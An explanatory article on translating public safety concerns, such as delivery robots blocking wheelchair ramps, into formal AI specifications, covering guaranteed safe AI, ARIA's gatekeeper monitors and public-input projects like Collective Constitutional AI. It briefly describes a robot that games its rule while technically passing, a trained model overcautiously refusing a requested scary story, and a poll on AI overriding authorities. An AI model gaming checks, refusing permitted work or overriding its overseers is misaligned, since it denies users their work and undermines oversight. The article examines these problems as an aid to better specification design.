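# Turning Ordinary People's Safety Concerns into Formal Requirements for AI Systems

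## What is a formal safety requirement, and why ask the public for one?

A formal safety requirement, or formal specification, is a requirement written in a mathematical language so that a computer can check whether a behaviour meets it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that control engineers routinely write such requirements, for example to guarantee that a robot will not collide with anything. Specialists write nearly all of them, and most people who live with the machines cannot read them. Some researchers now want AI systems to come with mathematical proofs of safety, which would require someone to decide what "safe" means in each case and write that definition formally.

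We will use one complaint as the example throughout: "The delivery robots should never block the ramp when someone in a wheelchair needs it." The ramp is the short slope between pavement and road at a crossing, called a curb cut in the US. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a power wheelchair, was crossing Forbes Avenue when she found a delivery robot stopped on the ramp ahead of her. It stayed there as the walk signal ran out. In her account on the National Center on Disability and Journalism's website, she describes sitting in the street as the traffic light turned green, before she managed to squeeze past. The university paused its tests of the robots after she posted about the incident on Twitter, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019).

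### The ramp rule, symbol by symbol

Here is one way to write the complaint in temporal logic, a logic with operators for time:

G ( (near ∧ blocked) → F≤5 ¬blocked )

The symbols read as follows.

- G (for "globally") means "always". Whatever stands in the brackets after it must hold now and at every later moment.
- "near" is true whenever a wheelchair user is near the ramp, and "blocked" is true whenever a robot is standing on it.
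- ∧ means "and".
- → means "if … then". The rule demands something only when the left side is true, so a day on which no wheelchair user comes by satisfies it automatically.
- F (for "finally") means "eventually", at some moment from now on. The ≤5 attached to it is a time bound, in seconds.
- ¬ means "not".

In plain English, the requirement is that whenever a wheelchair user is near and a robot is standing on the ramp, the ramp must be clear within five seconds.

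A computer can check this rule against a log of what happened. Suppose a wheelchair user arrives at second 10 and finds a robot on the ramp. The rule holds if the robot leaves at second 14, but fails if it leaves at second 17, because then the ramp was never clear between seconds 10 and 15.

Without the time bound, the rule would be nearly useless to Ackerman, because a robot that left the ramp an hour later would still satisfy "eventually". Linear temporal logic (LTL) has "always" and "eventually" but no clock, so it can only specify the order of events. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds clock times and measured quantities, so it can also define "near" as a distance, such as "less than three metres away". The distance chosen matters too, because with three metres the five seconds would have started only when Ackerman was almost at the kerb and the signal was already ending.

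### What a proof would add

Dalrymple and colleagues want assurance in advance about what a system will do, which a log of one robot's actions on one day can't give. Their family of approaches, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a program that checks or proves that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

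For the ramp, the world model would cover the robot's motors and brakes, the slope, the other robots and the people. People are the hardest of these to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a modeller can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier then checks the rule against every item on the list. A wheelchair user might approach from either side, quickly or slowly, and the proof must hold in every case.

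The verifier then produces a proof that the rule always holds, or a weaker result such as an upper limit on the probability that it fails. Testing alone is not enough for them. If a car drives a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. That estimate may stop applying if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

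They also rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 3, people write a limited property by hand, one that is fairly easy to express. At level 7, the specification covers everything humans might want in every context. The ramp rule looks like level 3, but "near" depends on a robot recognising a wheelchair, probably with a trained neural network. That puts the rule at level 4, where specifications combine logic with learned components. People with mobility disabilities have noticed this weak point without using formal logic. In the interviews behind *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), nine participants doubted that sidewalk robots could navigate around them, since mobility aids move differently from people on foot. Several said they would feel safer if the robots showed they could recognise a disability.

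### A proof inherits the specification's mistakes

A robot could satisfy the formula by waiting on the ramp and rolling off for half a second every five seconds, while a wheelchair user sits in the road. Whenever the ramp is blocked, it clears within five seconds, so a verifier would correctly certify the robot.

Nobody who made the complaint would accept this robot. The formula can be fixed by requiring the ramp to become clear and then stay clear until the person has crossed, but somebody has to notice the problem, and proving that the robot satisfies the formula won't reveal it. The robot's behaviour is less far-fetched than it looks, because a controller rewarded for fast deliveries will tend towards whatever permitted behaviour delays them least. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, and conclude that a specification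 may have to be highly accurate if a strong planner is to work under it.

Mistakes in the world model are different, because their effect can at least be quantified. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a rule proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a step lasts one second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is still about 97% over an eight-hour day, which is 28,800 steps. Over 300 such days it falls to about 0.02%, which is too low to be useful, although the robot may in fact behave well. The bound has no term for a specification that leaves out what people wanted, so the creeping robot still passes with probability 1.

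Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that the system meets the specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification matches what people meant. Software can do most of the verification once it has a model of the system and a formula to check. Validation requires someone to go back to the people who made the complaint.

### From a complaint to an approved rule

The route from complaint to rule breaks down into seven steps, and meaning can leak out at every one.

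| Step | What happens to the ramp complaint | How meaning can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Residents describe their trouble with robots | People who already avoid the crossing never speak up |
| Clarify | Someone asks them what "block" and "needs" cover | The interviewer's guesses fill every gap that nobody asks about |
| Set the risk level | People choose how often a failure is tolerable | They may have a different failure in mind from the one in the rule |
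| Translate | An engineer or a language model writes the formula | Half a second of clear ramp counts as a clear ramp |
| Check | Tools test the formula on examples and verify the robot | The examples include only situations that someone thought of |
| Approve | Residents accept or reject the rule | Most of them judge a paraphrase or a picture of it |
| Revise | New complaints lead to changes | A repair for one case alters others, and the old approval no longer fits |

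Translation attracts the most technical attention, and losses are easiest to catch there because a reader can compare the sentence with the formula. Losses in the first step are harder to catch because they leave nothing to compare. Verification itself is half of one step in this process.

### ARIA pays for the work, then changes course

The clearest attempt to fund research on these steps comes from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to back ambitious research. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024, directed by David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper. The original plan was to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that use a world model and a specification to monitor other AI systems and keep their behaviour safe.

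In October 2024 ARIA opened a call for social scientists, lawyers, economists and political scientists. The call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4m to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. The first open problem it listed was how representative groups of people could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risk in a form that could feed into the software. Another was how to handle bargaining mathematically when stakeholders' tolerances for risk cannot be reconciled. A third was how to elicit "societal risk curves", which relate the frequency of accidents to the number of deaths. Domain experts had a separate place in the programme, with their own tools for building world models and specifications.

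ARIA funded six teams. Judging by the titles on its *Safeguarded AI* page, the two projects closest to the ramp problem are Markus Brill's at the University of Warwick, on aggregating people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's at the AI & Democracy Foundation, on deliberative specifications. The others concern AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI laboratories, and ways to verify safety without exposing private information. The whole £3.4m is under 6% of the programme's budget, and only part of it went to public input into specifications.

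The programme then changed direction. It had planned a single £18m grant for machine-learning research, with applications due on 1 October 2025 (ARIA, 2025), but stopped the selection close to that deadline. In an interview dated 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had exceeded his expectations for a year, and that he expected many of the capabilities he had planned to fund to arrive by default. He thought the money would do more good in a broader set of tools for modelling and proof.

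In a 2026 note on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA then cancelled a planned round on applications to cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical machinery, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. It wrote that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might stay out of open circulation. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director. Her revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds a second reason for the change in focus, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18m went to tooling.

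The six teams kept their contracts, and Ammann kept the goal that specifications should reflect something "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". Money for a next stage is harder to find. ARIA had promised a further £1m for evaluating the systems' effects on society, with a call expected around late 2026. Late that year, its *Safeguarded AI* page listed one open call, for cybersecurity. The £1m call may just be late, but the timing is awkward because, by Ammann's own account, specifications become more important as AI makes proofs easier to write. Trust then "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans have to understand and audit.

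### Should the public have a say at all?

Dalrymple and colleagues build public involvement into their definition. The specification of a guaranteed safe system encodes society's risk criteria, which collective deliberation should "ideally" settle. They also argue that written specifications make democratic oversight easier, since outsiders can read and challenge a stated rule in a way that they cannot challenge an opaque training process. (Outsiders who read logic, at any rate.)

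The affected people also know things that engineers don't. One participant in *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* said that if she came across a line of small robots near a curb cut, she might choose to stop, even if she had urgent business. The ramp formula misses this case, because robots queued beside the ramp could all stay off it and still keep a person from using it.

People will voice such concerns whether or not anyone uses them. CBS News Chicago's *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots* reported that more than 800 Chicago residents signed a petition to pause the city's delivery-robot pilot over safety and accessibility, and that an alderman asked for residents' views before deciding on an expansion. But a petition like this can only affect whether the pilot continues. It doesn't produce a requirement for the robots, such as a rule about ramps.

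One argument for leaving specifications to domain experts is that a small error in a formula can be ruinous and takes training to find, as the creeping robot shows. Much of a specification is also a matter of fact, such as braking distances. In many fields the people who know what can go wrong are professionals, and the pharmaceutical supply-chain team that ARIA showcases interviewed more than 80 of them. Residents of a neighbourhood would have even less to deliberate about in the specification for a firewall.

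The official who manages Santa Monica's robot programme, which has 50 to 100 machines on the streets, told Tu in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* that complaints are rare. This is weak evidence that the public is not very worried, because someone who stops and waits for the robots to go does not file a complaint.

The case for relying on experts is stronger for how to write a rule than for what it should require. An engineer can establish that a robot needs, say, two seconds to get off the ramp, but engineering expertise doesn't determine whether a person should have to wait in a traffic lane for five. The formula doesn't separate these two kinds of question neatly. The meaning of "near" depends both on how far the robot's cameras can see and on how early someone in a wheelchair should be able to count on a clear way across, so engineers and wheelchair users have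 to settle it together.

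## Should a few people deliberate at length or many answer briefly?

If engineers and wheelchair users are to decide together what "near" means, someone must choose how many people to ask and for how long. A city that can pay for 1,600 hours of residents' time could ask 100 people for two full days each, or 9,600 people for ten minutes each.

James Fishkin, the political scientist who devised the deliberative poll, sees a trilemma in trying to count every voice equally, involve as many people as possible, and have them all think the issue through. Elections achieve equality and wide participation, but without much deliberation. Online forums allow many people to discuss an issue, but organised interests can dominate them. Small groups chosen at random offer equality and discussion, but leave nearly everyone out. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues,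 2026) starts from this trilemma.

### Four ways of asking

Organisers of a citizens' panel draw names by lot and adjust the draw until the group matches the population on traits such as age, gender and region. Members hear from and question experts, talk in small groups and agree on written recommendations. A panel on delivery robots might spend a weekend with an engineer, a few wheelchair users and a manager from the delivery company, and finish with a recommendation such as "A robot must be off the ramp before a wheelchair user gets there."

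A deliberative poll produces percentages instead of a text. Researchers survey a random sample, give everyone the same balanced briefing, let them discuss it in small groups, and then repeat the survey. The share who would accept a five-second wait at the ramp might fall from 60% before the discussion to 35% after it. To know whether the discussion caused the change, the researchers need a control group that answers both surveys but skips the discussion, because opinions also change on their own. Many of the teams in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) found that public views on AI changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

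Polis is an open-source website for mapping opinion. Anyone with the link can write a short statement, such as "Robots should wait off the ramp", and vote on other people's statements. The software groups people who voted similarly and shows which statements the groups agree on and which they disagree on.

A statement can win a majority without having agreement across groups. Suppose voters split equally between people who like robot deliveries and people who want the robots gone. "Ban the robots" gets 10% in the first group and 95% in the second, a narrow majority overall, while "Keep robots off the ramps" gets 80% and 90%. One simple score for cross-group agreement multiplies the shares, which gives 0.095 for the ban and 0.72 for the ramp statement. A statement then needs support from both groups to score well, however large either group is.

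In an AI-led interview, a chatbot asks a fixed list of questions and makes up its own follow-ups. The biggest example is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to an interview, and within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken one, in 70 languages. Claude then sorted the answers into categories. On average, people voiced 2.3 separate concerns about AI. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever run, and The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls that claim plausible.

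There is little evidence on how well chatbots interview people. Rogers and Carlsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert interviewer or an AI. The two kinds of interview lasted about as long, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out roughly 65% more text. According to *AInterviewer* (2026), which reports on the same experiment, this is probably because human interviewers need time to think up and type their next question. Answers to individual questions tended to be longer with a human, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions. The AI was a small model that the researchers ran themselves, so a current model would probably do better. The researchers did not compare the AI with an expert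 interviewer.

### How many people before somebody mentions the ramp?

Suppose that 1% of residents use a wheelchair. A random panel of 100 residents then has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including no wheelchair users, and about a 74% chance of including at most one. If there is one, that person would have to speak for every wheelchair user in the city.

Finding rarer concerns takes far more people. If one resident in 1,000 has a particular worry, the chance of missing it with n random respondents is 0.999ⁿ. To get that below 5%, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, which rounds up to 2,995.

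| Random respondents | Chance of missing a 1-in-100 concern | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 concern |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 82% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 3,000 | practically zero | 5% |

These figures assume that everyone who has the concern mentions it. If only one in five does so unprompted, the 2,995 becomes about 15,000. With a short questionnaire that never asks about crossings, the share could easily be lower than one in five.

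Organisers who already suspect which group is affected need far fewer respondents if they ask that group directly. Suppose one wheelchair user in ten has a worry that nobody else has. In a city where 1% of people use wheelchairs, one person in 1,000 has that worry, so organisers need about 3,000 random respondents for a 95% chance of including someone who has it. If they ask only wheelchair users, they need 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. The larger sample is therefore mainly useful when nobody knows whom to ask. A pavement robot, for example, may well trouble people its designers never thought of, such as someone who walks with a frame and can't step round it.

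### Finding a hazard and weighing it

One credible report is enough to establish that robots block ramps. A specification that leaves out this hazard is wrong whether 0.1% or 10% of residents mentioned it. A process for finding hazards should therefore reach as many different people as possible and keep every report.

When people weigh trade-offs, the proportions do matter, and so does whether respondents understand what they would be giving up. Should a robot wait off the ramp for everyone who might want to cross, if deliveries then take longer? Should it reverse into the cycle lane to clear the ramp faster? Increasing a random sample from 100 people to 1,000 cuts the margin of error from about ten percentage points to about three, but it doesn't ensure that respondents know a robot needs two seconds to get moving.

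A public process can produce a formula for weighing competing concerns, as the rules for allocating donor kidneys in the United States show. The older system counted time on the waiting list and the years of life that a recipient could expect to gain. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues recount, people objected that this might disadvantage older patients and some demographic groups, and that it ignored how urgent a case was. Many rounds of public consultation led to an algorithm that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it. But the process took 20 years, and delivery robots will need requirements sooner than that.

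### What changes when people deliberate

Research on citizens' assemblies has found mixed results, though people usually hope that discussion will make participants better informed and bring them closer together. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that assemblies have brought opinions together in some cases and driven them apart in others. They have led to both better and worse decisions, and have made people both more and less likely to take part in politics afterwards.

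The same paper contains some of the better-controlled evidence on this question. A team mostly at Google DeepMind built a mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. About five people, who never talk to each other, each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many candidate group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system runs a ranked-choice election on those predicted rankings. Participants then see the top drafts, rank them themselves, and write criticisms of the winner. The machine writes a revised set, and they vote again.

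To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were trained amateurs, so professionals might have done better.

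The study also tested whether mediation changed minds. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a four-to-one split counts as 60 points and an even split as zero. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after groups worked with the machine, and in one cohort the share of groups in unanimous agreement went from 23% to 39%. In a control group, another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their agreement did not change, so seeing what others thought was not enough to raise it.

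Opinion drifted somewhat towards the larger side, with the initial majority growing in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26%. But minority opinions had a weight of 0.36 in the statements revised after criticism, although minorities made up 29% of people on average.

This protection only helps people who are in the group. If 1% of residents use a wheelchair, about 95% of random groups of five contain no wheelchair user, and the machine can't give extra weight to an opinion that nobody submitted. The researchers also ran a three-week online assembly with 200 people chosen to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region, but not disability. That assembly had no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts, so if a group is wrong about braking distances, the machine will repeat the error in a well-written statement.

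It is unclear whether the agreement lasts, because participants gave their final views immediately after the last round. Opinions on five of the assembly's nine questions showed some sign of moving in a consistent direction. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not shift. A city that wanted to keep a panel's answer in a robot's specification for years would benefit from asking the same people again six months later.

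In 2026 other researchers tried AI as a facilitator in live group conversations, with more modest results. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) had groups of three discuss how to divide money between charities. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with either of two kinds of AI facilitation, and people felt equally heard in all three conditions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), with 414 participants, tested a task closer to hazard-finding, in which groups chose between candidates and the decisive facts had to come out in discussion. An AI that addressed the whole group did best at bringing out those facts, and in half of its groups at least two people ended up with all the key facts about the best candidate. But people in these groups did not clearly send more messages containing specific information than people in groups where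 an AI helped members individually. If the advantage holds up, it matters for safety, because only one person in a group may have experienced a particular problem, such as getting stuck behind a robot.

*Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the Habermas Machine's design overrates agreement as an aim of deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection, that Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be steered towards consensus. But Tessler and his co-authors argue in the 2024 paper that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where everyone stands.

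Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements, which are hard to turn into formal requirements. Nearly everyone would vote for "Robots should be considerate of all pedestrians", but no engineer could write a formula from it because it leaves out the number of seconds, which people disagree about and a specification needs.

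### What goes wrong with each design

People who answer an open call are rarely typical. Anthropic's interviewees were all active Claude users, who had presumably found it worth using, and the interview asked about hopes before fears. Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans, weighted to match the census, that included people who don't use AI. Among those who never use AI, 70% worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who use it daily at work. A delivery company that surveyed people through its own app would have the same problem, since it would mostly hear from customers who like robot delivery.

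No online process can reach everyone. OpenAI reported that most of its ten teams had serious trouble recruiting across the digital divide, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team, working in the Philippines, found that speech-recognition software worked poorly with Tagalog and other local languages.

Even when the right person answers, the concern can disappear in the analysis. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, gives an invented example in which 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 of them raise its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An automated summary may file those comments under "community impact" or drop them altogether. They make up 2% of the total, the same share as geopolitics, the smallest category in the main write-up of Anthropic's study. A worry shared by one interviewee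 in 1,000 would have come up about 80 times in that study, well below that share. The coverage arithmetic shows only that somebody will raise the ramp, and their answer may still go unread.

Panels are expensive, and they take days that people with two jobs or heavy caring duties may not have. Organisers also choose the question, the briefing and the experts, which may settle much of the outcome in advance. If the company's question is how long a robot may stay on a ramp, the panel may never get to discuss whether robots belong on narrow pavements. Confident speakers can dominate the discussion, and some people say what they think others want to hear. A chatbot interview avoids both of these problems because no other participants are listening.

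Using simulated participants to avoid both sets of problems raises difficulties of its own. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate policy on behalf of invented people, who were so easily satisfied that the researchers had to switch to dividing a fixed budget to get any real disagreement. In a later trial with 746 real people, most preferred taking part themselves to having an agent speak for them.

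### Using one design to feed the other

Broad input is better for finding hazards and long discussion is better for weighing them, so the obvious design does both in that order. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who designs citizens' assemblies, proposes this for AI as a whole. She would start with a worldwide consultation through the big chatbots, which could produce a draft within months. People would then test and correct the draft in online discussions with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier versions. If time ran short, the earlier draft would still stand.

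Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest a different chain, which keeps each discussion small as the number of participants grows. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The mediator would find a common statement for each table, merge those statements ten at a time, then merge the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which is easier than checking one summary of 1,000 opinions.

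This structure works well for weighing concerns but poorly for finding hazards. A ramp problem that comes up at one table has to get through a merger with nine other tables and then another with nine other clusters, and every merger favours what most people share. Hazards therefore need a separate path. For the delivery robots, the city could collect complaints through an open website and AI-led interviews, and interview 30 or so wheelchair users directly. Staff would then merge duplicates but delete nothing, however few people had raised a point. A panel would get the full list, with the original words attached, and decide what to require of the robots in each case. A useful safeguard from Weinberg is to show people how the software categorised their comment and let them flag mistakes.

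*Habermolt* (2026) identifies participants' attention as the limit on AI-mediated deliberation. An AI mediator can combine hundreds or thousands of opinions, which no human facilitator could do, but participants still have to read, write and come back. Reading a list of 400 hazards would take most of a weekend before the panel had weighed any of them, so somebody would have to group them first.

### Is this democracy at all?

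Henry Farrell, a political scientist, thinks most of this debate is too narrow. He argues that proposals for democratic AI keep returning to random selection and polite discussion, and leave out the struggle over power and resources that makes up real politics. His post *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, in his newsletter Programmable Mutter, draws on a paper he wrote with Hahrie Han.

Farrell borrows his main argument from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation*. A randomly chosen panel represents the public as a map represents a country, by resembling it. A map can provide information about a country but can't make commitments on its behalf. Nobody elected the panel, it doesn't report back to anyone, and it has usually broken up by the time the public hears its recommendations. A company or government can then ignore any conclusion it dislikes. Farrell doesn't think the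 people involved are insincere. He guesses that engineers like panels because representing a large population with a small sample is a familiar technical problem, while companies like them because panels lend legitimacy to awkward decisions and leave companies in control of the profitable ones.

This objection is serious for weighing but has little force for hazard-finding, where the engineers lack information. Landemore was not answering Farrell, but her proposal accepts much of his point. She wants governments to give assemblies official standing, money and a commitment to act on the results. She also grants that a consultation run through commercial chatbots would have limited legitimacy, but argues that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected them without starting again.

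The robot case so far favours Farrell, since the University of Pittsburgh paused its tests after Ackerman's post, without a panel. But public pressure is a poor way to choose between three seconds and five, and it depends on somebody having the time and the followers to create it. A city that licenses the robots could combine public pressure with a panel by promising, before the panel meets, either to write the panel's rule into the operating permit or to publish its reasons for refusing. If the city broke that promise, wheelchair users' organisations would have something definite to campaign about.

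## What have public processes on AI produced, and could a machine check it?

Most public consultations on AI have so far produced percentages or general principles. A few have produced rankings of example answers or sets of test questions, which a computer can use more directly. AI companies paid for many of these consultations. In the paper behind The Living Library's *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects*, Canning Malkin and Nardine Alnemr review projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned.

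### Polls give percentages

Meta's Community Forum on Generative AI, run with the Behavioral Insights Team and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, was a deliberative poll of 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The poll recorded people's views on the future of AI chatbots in each country before and after they deliberated, according to *Science and Technology*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law.

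In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on the Colorado Consumer AI Act. The Act covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people, but it does not cover chatbots. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, along with consumers' rights and companies' legal duties. Control groups of 273 and 67 people provided a comparison. The Colorado group was so small that if 60% of it supported a proposal, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute describes a forum held a month later, in which 503 people from the US and India discussed how companies should build and deploy AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf.

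Results like these can inform a legislature or a company, but a computer can't check a system against "70% support". The check requires the proposal that people supported, stated definitely. Such proposals are easier to write for decisions about jobs and homes than for chatbots, because those decisions leave records. Suppose a poll supported the rule "A landlord must tell an applicant within seven days if software scored the application." This rule has the same form as the ramp rule, and because the scoring and the notice both have dates, a program could check it against the landlord's files.

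### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, went further and trained a chatbot on what the public wrote. Anthropic already trained its models on a "constitution", a list of principles. In training, the model writes two answers to the same question, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model learns to write answers like the ones picked. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) replaced Anthropic's list with one from the public and kept everything else the same.

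They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, but not on race, which the survey company did not track. They also turned away anyone who had not recently both read about generative AI and talked about it, because pilots without this filter attracted too much spam. Participants voted on each other's statements in Polis and could add their own after 30 votes. In total they sent in 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper's figure of 34 votes per person is really the average per statement.)

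The researchers then edited the statements in four steps.

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything out of scope, which left 275. Where they could, they rewrote a statement instead of deleting it, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."
2. They scored each statement for cross-group agreement by multiplying shares, as in the earlier robot example. Polis had found two groups, and the lowest score to make the list was 0.723, which takes about 85% agreement in both.
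3. Three people independently merged statements that expressed the same idea and settled their differences by consensus.
4. They reworded the results as instructions for the AI judge, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

The researchers set the cut-off in step 2 by the length of the list, not by how much agreement they thought was enough. They had counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, and they took public statements from the top until they also had 95, because they wanted a list of a length that the training method could handle. "Keep robots off the ramps", which scored 0.72 in the robot example, would have just missed the list. A slightly longer list would have included it, but the choice of length doesn't reflect how badly a blocked ramp affects a wheelchair user.

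Huang and colleagues acknowledge that each of these steps depended on their judgement. They published the data so that others could make different choices.

### What the rewording changed

One participant wrote, "The AI should always identify itself as AI immediately." The researchers merged this with two similar statements and fitted the result to their template, which produced "Choose the response that most identifies that the response is coming from an AI", with a further clause about not deceiving anyone. They dropped "always" and "immediately", the two words that an engineer could have translated most easily into a formal requirement.

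The template also turned a requirement into a comparison. If both of the model's answers hide that they come from an AI, the judge still has to pick one, and neither counts as a violation. This is fine for training, which requires only a ranking of the two answers, but a verifier needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Only two of the 75 principles kept a flat ban, in the words "Do NOT choose". One concerns showing users how to harm themselves and the other advice on unlawful acts.

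Another principle on the public list is "Choose the response that is least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public list refused, and the model trained on Anthropic's list wrote one. The person who first suggested the idea may have wanted an AI that doesn't frighten people, and probably didn't object to scary stories. But the AI judge can apply the principle to any pair of answers, even when the user has asked for a scary story.

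The public list also favours answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". The researchers asked both models whether they could learn new things. The public model said it got smarter as it saw more data, while the other said, more accurately, that its knowledge came from its initial training. Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models, so these examples don't show how often such differences occur, but they do show the same problem as the creeping robot.

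On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous, the public model also showed less bias than the standard model on all nine dimensions, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. That fits a principle participants contributed about accessibility for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list lacked. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics. Human raters found the standard model slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which means they would prefer it in about 53% of comparisons.

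None of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles. Huang and colleagues say so, and *C3AI* (2025) points to the same gap. It isn't obvious how to measure this for most of the list.

### OpenAI asked about examples

OpenAI had earlier funded ten teams to experiment with public input. In August 2025 it published the results of its own consultation on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the US. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts where the right answer was debatable, and explained the rankings. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec.

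OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model and had it rank the same answers. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. In the other, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought the ranking closer to the public's. The researcher noticed, for example, that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also weighed risks that participants had not considered, such as someone exploiting a permissive rule for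 mass manipulation. OpenAI lists as a limitation of the study that it did not show participants the final proposals.

Rankings have an advantage over principles, because a computer can test a proposed rule against them. If 90% of people prefer answer B to answer A and a rule puts A first, the rule is probably wrong, or at least needs a reason. But the result depends on how a model interprets the rule. OpenAI's example is the Model Spec sentence "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." Two models can interpret it differently and rank the answers differently, so the 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the results may change with the model that does the ranking.

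OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms that the company is investing in.

### Turning opinions into tests

The Collective Intelligence Project has since worked on a larger scale. *Democracy and AI* reports that in 2025 the project ran six deliberative dialogues with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. In the results, 28% of participants agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. The project reports that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to question their assumptions and decide what to evaluate.

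Its second programme, Weval, lets people without technical training write tests for AI models. In one exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives worked out what counts as political bias in a chatbot. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, and the project reports over 70% consensus across political groups. In India, 20 medical professionals reviewed questions for a test of health advice in three languages. A separate Indian project, Samiksha, collected more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages and over 100,000 evaluations by human workers.

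Of everything these processes have produced, these outputs come closest to something a machine can run. But unlike a proof, such a test covers only a sample of cases. If a chatbot passes all 400 prompts, and they are a fair sample of what people ask, one can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 0.75% of the time, which still allows about 7,500 failures in a million conversations.

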